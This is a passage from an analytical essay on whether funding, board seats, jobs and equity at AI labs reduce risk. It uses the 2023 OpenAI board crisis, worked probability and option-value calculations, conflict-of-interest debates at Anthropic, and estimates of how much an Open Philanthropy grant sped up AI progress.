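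Toner's position was also less secure than it looked. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He testified that he thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and that he discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

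*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman. They named Murati interim chief executive. Within days they had replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had offered to hire them all to work under Altman. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too.

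Altman returned as chief executive within the week, and Toner and McCauley resigned. Toner testified that Murati had failed to tell her staff how much her own complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati had waited to see which side would prevail, without realizing how much her own position would influence the outcome.

The directors had real formal power and used all of it. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that allowing that would betray its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Few directors of any company would go that far, yet the board still couldn't keep Altman out, because the employees and the computing power could go to Microsoft.

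Microsoft's exact role is disputed. A lawyer for Musk called the company instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of a new board. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and said the company was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. Whatever Nadella intended, the offer of jobs made the employees' threat believable.

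Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News). Murati had many complaints about Altman but thought the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He admitted that much of his memo was second-hand and that it hadn't occurred to him to check it with the people it named.

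The trial did not settle who was right, because Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge then adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. All the main witnesses also have reputations to protect. But nobody disputes the sequence of events, which matters most for estimating influence.

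Toner said in an interview at the time that the November 2023 dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). At the trial, she described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause, including problems with honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's later review likewise found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors were fighting for the ability to supervise the company, which they would have needed before they could influence any particular safety decision.

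Later critics on the forums took the failure as proof that the grant had bought nothing. Some added that it had helped OpenAI with safety-washing, the use of safety work or safety language to gain trust that a company's conduct doesn't merit. One defender replied that traders on prediction markets had thought it plausible, just after the dismissal, that Altman would stay out. If he had, the same critics would probably have called the seat a bargain. This is a good reply to the claim that failure was inevitable, but it concerns only the last of several steps, and the chance of success depends on all of them.

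Another commenter thought buying the seat had been reasonable and the mistake was losing it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team and its Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board after November 2023, and nobody can know whether they would have prevented this if they had stayed.

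### Influence as a chain

Most people can only guess at the chance that a board seat will make a lab safer, but the chance of each necessary step is easier to estimate. The funder's representative, or a like-minded successor, must still hold the seat when an important decision comes up. That person must learn of the decision in time, and must then have enough votes or persuade enough people. Finally, the decision must remain in effect.

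Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values, the calculation is:

q = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seat is still held | 0.5 | 0.5 | Toner had succeeded Karnofsky, though colleagues discussed asking her to leave |
| The holder learns in time | 0.6 | 0.3 | Not before ChatGPT's launch; in 2023 executives supplied evidence privately |
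| The holder has the votes or persuades | 0.4 | 0.12 | Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman |
| The decision sticks | 0.5 | 0.06 | Altman returned within days |

None of the four chances looks hopeless, but multiplied together they give only a 6 per cent chance of success. Using that figure instead of the 20 per cent the funder guessed in the earlier example is a discount of 70 per cent.

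That is enough to turn a net benefit into a net loss. In the earlier example, the support broke even at a 10 per cent chance of influence if it sped up AI by one month, and at 20 per cent if it sped up AI by two. With q at 6 per cent and B still at 2 points, the expected benefit is 0.12 points, so the funder loses 0.08 points with a one-month speed-up and 0.28 with two. The support is worth giving only if it speeds up AI by less than about 18 days.

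A funder can also use these steps to decide what to negotiate. If a contract guaranteed the right to name a director, the first chance might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The product would then be almost 11 per cent, just above break-even for a one-month speed-up. A right to advance notice of major releases would similarly raise the second chance. The last step is the hardest to write into a contract, because no clause can oblige 750 people to keep working for a company they want to leave.

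A failed attempt can also do damage. In the example, there is a 6 per cent chance that the director wins the argument but the decision is later reversed. If each reversal weakens the lab's board and adds half a point of risk, the expected benefit falls from 0.12 points to 0.09. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where Toner and McCauley gave up their seats when Altman returned.

### Votes, information, persuasion and employment

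An obvious objection to the chain is that anybody can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in those chances. Four steps at 0.5 give about 6 per cent, four at 0.6 give 13 per cent, and four at 0.7 give 24 per cent. Few people judging the inside of a company can tell a 0.5 from a 0.6, but across four steps that difference doubles the result.

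People also forget that success at one step makes success at the others more likely. A director who hears about decisions early probably has good relations with the staff, and so is more likely than average to persuade them. Someone who estimates each step separately and multiplies the estimates, as if the steps were independent, will usually get a probability that is too low.

The chain also follows only one route to influence, while a board seat offers several. A director can vote, pass on or ask for information, and persuade people in private without a vote. An executive who expects a director's question may behave better before anyone asks it. A funder's friends may also take jobs at the lab and do the safety work themselves.

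Suppose the voting route has the 6 per cent chance from the example, private persuasion has 5 per cent, and the hiring of safety researchers that would not otherwise have happened has 4 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14

This is more than twice the figure for voting alone. It passes the break-even point for a one-month speed-up, though not for two.

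But the routes are rarely independent. A chief executive who resists oversight can keep information from the board, ignore private advice and close a safety team, which would make all the routes fail for the same reason. The combined chance is then closer to 6 per cent than to 14. A funder should therefore count a second route only after naming a realistic situation in which the first would fail and the second would still work.

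More decisions don't automatically help either. A director who attends for five years may get five chances to influence an important decision. If any one success would remove the full 2 points of risk, the extra chances are very valuable. With the same invented values, and a single 0.5 chance of keeping the seat for all five years, the chance of at least one success is about 24 per cent. But if the 2 points are spread over the five decisions, at 0.4 points each, the expected benefit is 0.12 points, the same as before.

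The OpenAI case tests these routes very unevenly. It is a severe test of formal votes, because dismissing the chief executive is a board's strongest power and the directors had a majority. We can't infer from one failure how often votes fail, and a better-prepared board with Murati openly on its side might have won. But anyone estimating q should assume ordinary directors acting in a hurry on incomplete information, because labs will mostly have directors like that.

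Board membership also did not guarantee that Toner or her colleagues heard about important products, and they learned most about Altman from executives who chose to talk. Sutskever testified that he had since learned the critical importance of first-hand knowledge. A seat therefore deserves a heavy discount at the second step if its holder has no independent way to check what management reports.

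The case tells us very little about persuasion, which was Karnofsky's main method for about four years, because almost everything about it is confidential. The events of November 2023 don't show that those years achieved nothing, since Karnofsky had left two years earlier, but defenders can't point to a specific decision that he changed. The fairest estimate of persuasion's effect is a wide range that includes zero.

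Employment mattered most in November 2023, though not in the way the safety community had hoped when it encouraged people to work at the labs. The staff had no votes on the board, but they overturned its decision in under a week by threatening to leave together. An individual employee has much less power. When OpenAI closed Campbell's team, she looked for another job at the company, found nothing that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left.

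The safety community has since regained a place on the board. In September 2026 Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He had shared a house with Karnofsky at the time of the grant and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the safety and security committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as a committee of its own board, so it has formal authority. Unlike Karnofsky, who joined as a donor's representative, Christiano has years of research experience inside the company. This may help him ask better questions and judge the answers, which would raise the chances at the second and third steps. It helps much less with the fourth, since OpenAI's employees can still leave if the board makes a decision they reject.

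## Keeping commitments reversible

In 2017 Open Philanthropy couldn't know whether its seat on OpenAI's board would change anything, or whether the grant would do more good than harm. Better estimates would have helped, and so would an easy way to withdraw. A reversible commitment is support that a backer can easily withdraw later, undoing most of its effects. The proposed rule is to prefer reversible commitments when it's unclear whether a bet will do more good than harm, because the backer may find out later.

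### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. An authority can postpone building but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who treat the average forecast as certain will choose irreversible projects too often.

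Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, the right to buy an asset later at a set price. Waiting has option value, which is the extra value of a choice that leaves room to act on what one learns later. Building uses up the option, so the company should wait until the expected profit covers both the cost of the factory and the lost option value.

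Suppose a funder can back a new lab. The lab has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, worth +10 on some scale of good done, and a 40 per cent chance of turning out badly, worth −12. If the funder waits a year instead, the lab will need help less, so the good outcome will be worth only +8. But the funder will have seen a signal, such as how the lab handled its first risky product, and can decline to back the lab if the signal is bad.

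| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait for a perfect signal | 0.6 × 8 | 4.8 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 75% of the time | 0.45 × 8 − 0.10 × 12 | 2.4 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 60% of the time | 0.36 × 8 − 0.16 × 12 | 0.96 |
| Wait, then commit whatever the signal | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 | 0 |

If the signal is right 75 per cent of the time, the funder backs a good lab 45 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.75) and a bad one 10 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.25). Waiting is better than committing now only if the signal is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

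It also matters whether the funder acts on the signal. A funder who waits and then commits regardless loses some of the gain without avoiding any of the harm. A funder who has the 75 per cent signal but acts on bad news only half the time gets 1.2, no better than committing at once.

A staged grant is a compromise between paying everything at once and waiting. Suppose the funder pays a third now and decides on the rest after seeing the 75 per cent signal. If good and harm both arrive in proportion to the payments, and the early start keeps the good outcome at 10, the plan is worth 2.6, slightly more than waiting. But all the harm may come with the first payment, for instance because the announcement spurs rivals. Stopping later then prevents none of it, and the staged grant is worth 1.2, the same as paying everything at once.

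### Stopping support and undoing its effects

Backers often find it easy to stop helping a lab but very hard to undo the effects of their past help. The table below lists kinds of support, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Support | How a backer stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staged grant | Withholds the next payment | Work already paid for, and the announcement |
| Board seat | Resigns | Past decisions; perhaps a less worried successor |
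| Job | Resigns, perhaps losing shares | Research and skills already contributed |
| Equity | Sells, once contracts allow it | The money the lab raised |
| Public approval | Retracts it publicly | Recruits and trust it has already attracted |
| Founding a lab | Leaves | The lab |

The middle of the order is debatable. For example, inventing an important training method is harder to reverse than many investments, even if the researcher later leaves. Equity is also harder to reverse than it looks. A shareholder in a listed company can sell in seconds, but the sale only changes who owns the shares. When FTX's bankrupt estate sold its Anthropic shares, Anthropic didn't have to return any of the $500 million FTX had invested.

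Selling a stake can even make things worse by the backer's own standards. Tallinn invested in DeepMind to displace investors who didn't care about safety. If an investor with that motive sells to someone who doesn't care about safety, the sale undoes the benefit of the investment and leaves the harm in place.

Anthropic's early backers also cannot use their shares to change the company's course. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a company belonging to the seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Both arrangements may protect Anthropic from investors who care only about profit, but they equally limit investors who are worried about its course.

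A lab that has grown can also do without its first supporters. The New York Times report that Jacobine reposted describes Moskovitz falling out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business. By the time of Anthropic's listing, he wanted every frontier lab to slow down. He could withhold further help, but neither company needed it.

### The promised reviews of the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy planned for the chance that it was wrong. It spread the $30 million over three years and promised an informal review each year, with a deeper one at the end of the term, before any renewal. It said publicly in advance that it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how well the two organisations agreed about risk. Renewal would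 depend on whether OpenAI seemed a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one.

Publishing the questions was good practice, but the questions were weak. OpenAI could do well on one of them just by advancing AI quickly, because that would keep it a leading lab. That question is about OpenAI's importance, which affects how much good or harm the grant could do but not which it does. None of the questions covered how much the grant had sped up AI. The "and/or" also allowed Open Philanthropy to renew its support for a lab it considered harmful, as long as it thought it was helping the lab improve. This is partly reasonable, because influence is most valuable at a lab that would otherwise do harm, but it leaves few findings that would give a funder a clear reason to stop.

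Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published any of the reviews. A forum user searched its website and the Effective Altruism Forum, found none, and asked whether anyone knew of one, but the only reply didn't point to any. The user guessed that the verdict had been unfavourable, because Open Philanthropy's database listed no later grants to OpenAI. The person who replied instead attributed the lack of grants to OpenAI becoming a limited-profit company in 2019, two years into the grant, which let it raise money from investors. An outsider can't tell from the lack of a renewal whether the review was damning, whether it was favourable but OpenAI no longer needed the money, or whether nobody carried it out.

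In 2019, the non-profit that Open Philanthropy had chosen to support took on investors it had to satisfy. Staged payments are meant for this kind of change, but Open Philanthropy had already paid out most of the money. It was often hesitant to supply too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI's other income made it easier to leave without wrecking the lab. But that income also meant that threatening to leave would have given it little influence.

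Open Philanthropy itself used a form of option value to argue for the grant. It thought that predicting and planning ten or more years ahead was very hard, and expected that working closely with OpenAI would better prepare it to "understand and react to" many possible situations than funding any single line of research would. Dixit and Pindyck also discuss investments whose early stages are worth making partly for what they teach. So a preference for keeping options open can favour getting involved, if the lessons are valuable, outsiders can't get them, and the first step does little harm.

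### Ties that make leaving costly

A grant can end on a fixed date, but the relationships around it usually last longer. Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei had led him to give up his OpenAI board seat, and it also gave him a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He later left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a problem, especially given his marriage. He remained on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

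Those steps were sensible, and disclosing the ties from the start was better than hiding them. But Open Philanthropy lost its chosen director at OpenAI and then the person who had overseen its grants. A funder that expects to back several rival labs should consider the risk of such losses when deciding whether to make the first deal.

Luke Muehlhauser faced a similar problem. He resigned from Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. One critic couldn't see why pushing for strong regulation should conflict with a board seat at a company that claims to want safety, and thought it reflected badly on Anthropic if it did. In either case, Muehlhauser could easily give up the seat, but it had become hard to combine with his other useful work.

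Shares create the same difficulty for staff. Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic to work on the character of its AI models, decided to accept equity. One reader questioned this because someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he also valued the money for donations and for his own security and family. He planned to take the shares, keep thinking about the decision, and give them up if he later decided he should.

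That plan looks reversible, but deciding to reverse it gets harder as the shares gain value. Another Anthropic employee replied that their equity hardly affected their judgement, and that they had never noticed thinking about it when arguing for commercially costly measures. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this but thought colleagues, status and a stable job were stronger sources of bias. This is plausible, but it is a reason to worry about those influences as well as equity.

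Carlsmith wondered whether companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash, without changing their total pay. This would remove much of the conflict of interest without asking individuals to give up most of their income. On the other side, one commenter said that an employee who argues for caution and owns shares can truthfully tell colleagues that they would all lose money.

The cost of leaving also depends on timing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, although employees must stay six months to keep any of their shares. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so.

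Before their shares vest, employees have a financial reason to stay. After that, they can resign and keep the shares, but they still lose money if they damage the company by speaking out. An early resignation like Coxon's is therefore unusually good evidence of sincerity, though it is based on only four months' experience. Few people who know a lab well will have nothing to lose by criticising it.

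### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Tallinn has described his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic would have found money without him, but his other reasons don't depend on that. He gives away more as he gets richer, and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly.

The second reason is a form of insurance. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar given to safety does two units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. AI shares triple in value in the fast case and halve in the slow one. An ordinary investment with the same average return grows by 75 per cent in either case. Each dollar invested in AI shares yields 3.25 units of good on average, compared with about 2.6 for the ordinary investment, because the AI shares are worth more when money does more good.

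Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and safety views or taking part in something Dai judged to increase the danger. Dai also worried that owning shares would bias Dai's thinking and statements about the company.

Tallinn accepted that approval was a serious consideration. It had given him pause at the time, and he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also conceded that critics have a fair point if one person's choice stands for the choices of everyone who reasons the same way. Dai didn't rely on that argument, and doubts that human decisions are linked closely enough for it to work.

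Dai's refusal was easier to reverse than Tallinn's investment. Anyone who declined in 2021 can buy Anthropic shares now, though at a far higher price, whereas Tallinn can't take back the endorsement he gave by leading the first round. But by refusing, Dai gave up money that could have paid for a great deal of safety work. How much that matters depends on what donors can still buy with such money.

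Tallinn's insurance argument also doesn't fully justify his founding stake, because it is only a reason to own AI shares. An investor can buy those from other shareholders on the stock market without giving any lab new money or lending it their reputation. Those shares would have returned much less than a founding stake, but an investor who chooses the founding stake for that reason still needs a separate argument that helping the lab does no harm.

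A policy once held by one investor now affects a much larger pool of money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the Anthropic shares committed to charity at about $144 billion, using the closing price on 23 November. This includes a fund owned by the company, shares pledged by employees, and Anthropic's matching contributions, which reach three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge. It excludes the seven founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes that promise as "voluntary, revocable", and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money.

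Much of the $144 billion may go to causes other than AI safety. But if only 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be almost ten times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the total by $14 billion, so charities that campaign to slow down AI may depend on donors whose gifts would shrink if the campaign succeeded.

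Giving shares away doesn't fully solve the problem. An employee who makes a binding pledge no longer gains personally from those shares, but the chosen charities still do, and matching multiplies their stake. Moskovitz's criticism on the day of the listing shows that a large charitable holding doesn't have to prevent criticism. But a spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna declined to name the non-profit that received their shares, so outsiders can't check how its holdings relate to its giving.

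Most holders can't sell yet either. Canelakes reports that contracts signed for the listing bar them from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365. A safety researcher who decided tomorrow to sell their shares to end the conflict of interest might have to wait until spring.

### Writing down the conditions for leaving

People can guard against drifting into permanent support by deciding in advance what would make them stop. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote a list of such conditions before starting and added to it as new issues arose, but was unwilling to publish it in full. The employee would quit if Anthropic seemed bad for the world on balance, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust disappeared without a good replacement, or if the leaders no longer seemed to have integrity. The employee would also quit if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible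 Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models grow more powerful, or misled the public about that policy. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

Other forum users thought these conditions were too loose to bind anyone, and their main example was the third version of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone with significant responsibility for the change acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments" and accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. One critic asked what could count as a violation if the company could rewrite any rule that became too burdensome. Another argued that the company had misled people, since most had understood the policy as a plain promise, and that the employee's own condition was already met.

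The employee replied that changing a policy and breaking it are completely different, and that the new version was a better response to the current situation. The employee then gave more specific examples of violations:

- putting knowingly misleading content in a risk report
- removing too much from reports meant for outside reviewers
- retaliating against somebody who reports a breach
- going ahead because a model adds little to existing risks, without approval from the board and the trust
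- breaking the policy's promises about pausing if Anthropic is in the lead

These are much better tests than a general loss of trust, because an observer could tell whether most of them had happened. But the critics are right that a condition tied to a company's policy weakens whenever the company weakens the policy. Someone who wants a firm condition could copy the policy's important sentences on the day they join and judge the company by those.

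The trust raises a similar problem. A critic argued that although the trust had the legal power to choose most directors, Anthropic's leaders greatly influenced the choices in practice. The employee considered the legal power important and called the trust's role meaningful oversight. If the critic is right, the trust could lose its independence without anyone abolishing it, and the employee's condition would never apply.

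Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company would approve his public writing about his work there, but that he could write freely on everything else as long as he spoke only for himself. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He can check this condition himself every few months, without access to the company's secrets.

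There is also a case against fixed lines. In his 2025 interview, Karnofsky wouldn't name a level of AI ability at which he would stop development if he ran a company. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just be dismissed. This is reasonable, since people writing a rule years ahead can't foresee the politics. But it leaves the decision to people with strong reasons to continue, when those reasons are strongest. A useful compromise is to write down events that force a review rather than a resignation, and to have an outsider with no shares take part.

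### The price of flexibility

Backers who can leave easily may have less influence. A founder choosing among investors will prefer one who will stay through a bad year, and may tell more to a director who can't quit and criticise the company the next day. In the earlier example of a funder buying a stake in a young lab, the stake was expected to lower risk by 0.4 percentage points through influence and raise it by 0.2 through a one-month speed-up. Suppose more flexible terms cut the chance of influence from 20 to 15 per cent. The benefit falls to 0.3 points, so the terms are worth having only if being able to leave cuts the expected speed-up to less than half a month. This is unlikely for founding money, which has most of its effect in the first year.

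The freedom to leave can also increase influence, but only if the lab needs the person who might leave. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to resign together. A small donor to a rich company has no such power. Flexible terms therefore suit a funder best when the lab is young and has few other supporters, which is also when the funder's money speeds up the lab most.

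Waiting also has a downside, which is greater if little time is left. In the example of the new lab, a year's delay reduced the good outcome from 10 to 8. With the 75 per cent signal, waiting is still the better choice unless delay reduces the good outcome below about 5.3. If help comes too late to shape the lab at all, even a perfect signal is useless. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On that timetable, a funder who starts now and reviews its support after three years will get one review, which may come too late to matter.

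Some Anthropic staff face this choice with their donations. According to one employee, many colleagues who could sell shares early used the proceeds to acquire more shares, because tax rules made this a way to give much more later. Another forum user replied that being a rich philanthropist is pointless if the world ends before the money is given away.

Declining to support a new lab can also be irreversible. A lab raises its first round and chooses its first directors only once, so a funder who waits for better evidence may miss the chance to take part in either. Arrow and Fisher favoured preservation because lost wilderness could not be restored, while land left wild could still be built on later. With a new lab, supporting and refusing may both be permanent, so option value is a reason to choose whichever leaves more room to correct a mistake. A small grant with a published review date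 often leaves that room, but leading a lab's founding round rarely does, because the lab will still exist if the investor changes their mind.

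## Estimating how much an intervention speeds up AI

A backer who stops supporting a lab can't undo the speed-up in AI that earlier support caused. The third proposed rule is to estimate this speed-up before helping a lab, write the estimate down and check it later.

### How safety work speeds up AI

Money is the simplest channel. It buys computing power and researchers' time, and it matters most to a lab that would otherwise run fewer or smaller experiments. Staff speed up a lab in much the same way. Even those who join to work on safety can speed it up by building training software that the whole company uses.

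A funder's accounts don't show how its prestige helps a lab. When a respected safety funder backs a lab, an engineer may apply for a job there, and an investor may take the lab more seriously.

Safety research can also produce methods that make AI more useful. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult its users earns more, and the company can spend the extra income on its next model. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, give engineers a score to raise. A team can train two versions of a model with different methods and keep the method that scores higher.

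Starting a new lab may have the largest effect, because it can change what other companies do. If a rival doubles its budget in response, most of the speed-up comes from the rival's extra spending.

### A procedure, and the OpenAI grant

For money, a rough estimate multiplies five numbers:

speed-up = s × (1 − r) × e × f × t

Here s is the share of the lab's spending that the support covers, and r is the support's replaceability, the part of it that others would have supplied anyway. The effect of spending on the lab's progress is e, so if 10 per cent more spending gives 5 per cent more progress, e is 0.5. Finally, f is the lab's effect on the whole field, and t is how long the support lasts. The result is a in the earlier formula, qB − ac.

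OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, according to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million covered 35 per cent. An estimate based on a widely quoted figure for OpenAI's cloud computing bill puts the total higher, at about $32 million. In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million and the share fell to 19 per cent. The 2019 return covers only the charity and not the new limited-profit company, so it doesn't show their combined spending. I assume that the last payment covered 10 per cent of that total.

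Suppose also that other donors would have replaced 80 per cent of the money, that e was 0.5, and that a tenth of the field's progress depended on OpenAI. For 2017 the sum is:

0.35 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 year ≈ 0.0035 years, or 1.3 days

The other two years add about one more day, for a total of 2.3 days.

| Part of the grant replaced | OpenAI's effect on the field (f) | Speed-up over three years |
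|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 2.3 days |
| 100% | 0.1 | None |
| None | 0.1 | 12 days |
| 80% | 0.5 | 12 days |
| None | 0.5 | 59 days |

Using $32 million for 2017 would change the main estimate by about three hours. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.5 would change it by more than nine days, and the right value of f can't be determined from tax returns. It should be high if you think OpenAI started the whole race, and low if you think Google would have reached the same point at about the same time.

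In the replies to Remmelt's post, one commenter said the grant would have been an amazingly good trade if it had made the race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment. Nick Laing's instinct was that the harm from a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh the benefit of that extra focus. Over ten years, a 0.001 per cent speed-up is 53 minutes and a 0.1 per cent speed-up is just under four days. The main estimate of 2.3 days falls between the two, much closer to Laing's figure.

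The grant may have sped up AI more through its endorsement of OpenAI than through its money. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people with the safety community's motives had brought AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. He knew that this was higher than most people's guesses, and he didn't credit the grant with most of the recruits. But if the endorsement led to just 2 per cent of that work, then on his figures it brought AI forward by 4 to 22 days, more than the money did in the main estimate.

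The same $30 million would speed up AI far less today, and it would also buy less influence. New labs now raise billions of dollars, and the grant would be 1.5 per cent of a $2 billion raise. If a hundredth of the field's progress depended on the new lab, and the other assumptions stayed the same, three years of support would bring AI forward by less than half an hour.

The formula assumes that a little more money brings a little more progress, so it fails when one backer may determine whether a lab exists. In that case, it is better to multiply the lab's whole effect by the chance that it would never have started without the support. If that chance is 5 per cent and the lab would speed up the field by six months, the expected speed-up is nine days, regardless of how much the backer gave.

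### Whether others would have paid

The forum commenter who had reviewed the correspondence about the OpenAI grant put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at effectively zero. This must be right, because OpenAI had already spent $11.2 million in 2016. The commenter's more useful point is that, with less money, OpenAI might have had to raise funds and set up its profit-making company before 2019, or its first donors might have given more. The commenter even hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, which is possible if OpenAI would otherwise have turned to commercial investors a year sooner.

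Another commenter replied that luck matters in research, and that money buys more chances to be lucky. The commenter imagined a lab paying $1 million for each draw from an urn. Each draw has a 1 per cent chance of being a winner, which represents a model impressive enough to attract large investors. A lab that can afford 100 draws has a 63 per cent chance of at least one winner, and another 30 draws raise that to 73 per cent. But a lab that can afford 1,000 draws is already almost certain to get a winner, so 30 more make no real difference.

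OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which would have paid for the 1,000 draws. Its tax returns suggest that OpenAI was much closer to the lab with 100 draws. ProPublica's figures show contributions totaling $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, including whatever Open Philanthropy had paid by then. At the end of 2018, OpenAI's net assets were $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that year's rate of spending. Without the $20 million due from Open Philanthropy by then, it would have needed another donor, a loan or deep cuts.

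This is fairly good evidence against assuming that the grant made no difference, but it isn't evidence that nobody else would have filled the gap. Organisations plan their spending around the money they expect, and OpenAI could have asked its founders for more of what they had pledged. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that Altman had lent OpenAI $10 million by 2016, as much as Open Philanthropy later gave in a year. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another research lab, also pointed out that OpenAI needed to find only $30 million to keep going, not the $1 billion it later raised from Microsoft. In their experience, investors would fund pure research based on a good story and some smaller milestones.

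The replacement rate of 80 per cent is a guess, consistent with both the thin reserves and the founders' wealth. The rate could be 100 per cent only if someone else would have supplied the same money on the same terms at the same time.

Tallinn went further about Anthropic, writing in a forum exchange that the founders could have started the company and raised as much money just as easily without safety-minded investors, perhaps at a better valuation. Investors had already backed other groups that left OpenAI. He thought the founders hadn't wanted venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. His critic accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, but thought it might have lost much of its support if the whole safety community had turned against it.

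Tallinn conceded that being able to point to "aligned" investors, who shared the founders' concerns, might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. Money and approval therefore need separate replacement rates, because a venture capital fund can supply $124 million but can't reassure a worried researcher that people with the same worries have examined the company and decided to back it. If early recruits mattered more to Anthropic than early money, Tallinn could be right about the money and still have sped the company up.

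Replacement also has effects outside the lab. If safety-minded investors kept a venture capital fund out of Anthropic, the fund could still put its money into another AI company. An investment that others would have fully replaced may therefore increase total spending on AI, even though it doesn't speed up the lab that receives it. Tallinn's hope of displacing money from investors indifferent to safety has the same weakness, because those investors could also fund other AI companies.

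### Learning from human feedback

An idea that few others are working on may be harder to replace than money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the example the safety community has argued about most. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and it later became a standard part of training chatbots, including ChatGPT.

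In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work as a necessary first step. Some researchers worry that people can't judge a very capable AI's actions, which would be a flaw in basic RLHF. Christiano thought few would take this flaw seriously until somebody had built the method and seen it fail. More ambitious proposals also use parts of RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers still have to train them on expensive human judgements.

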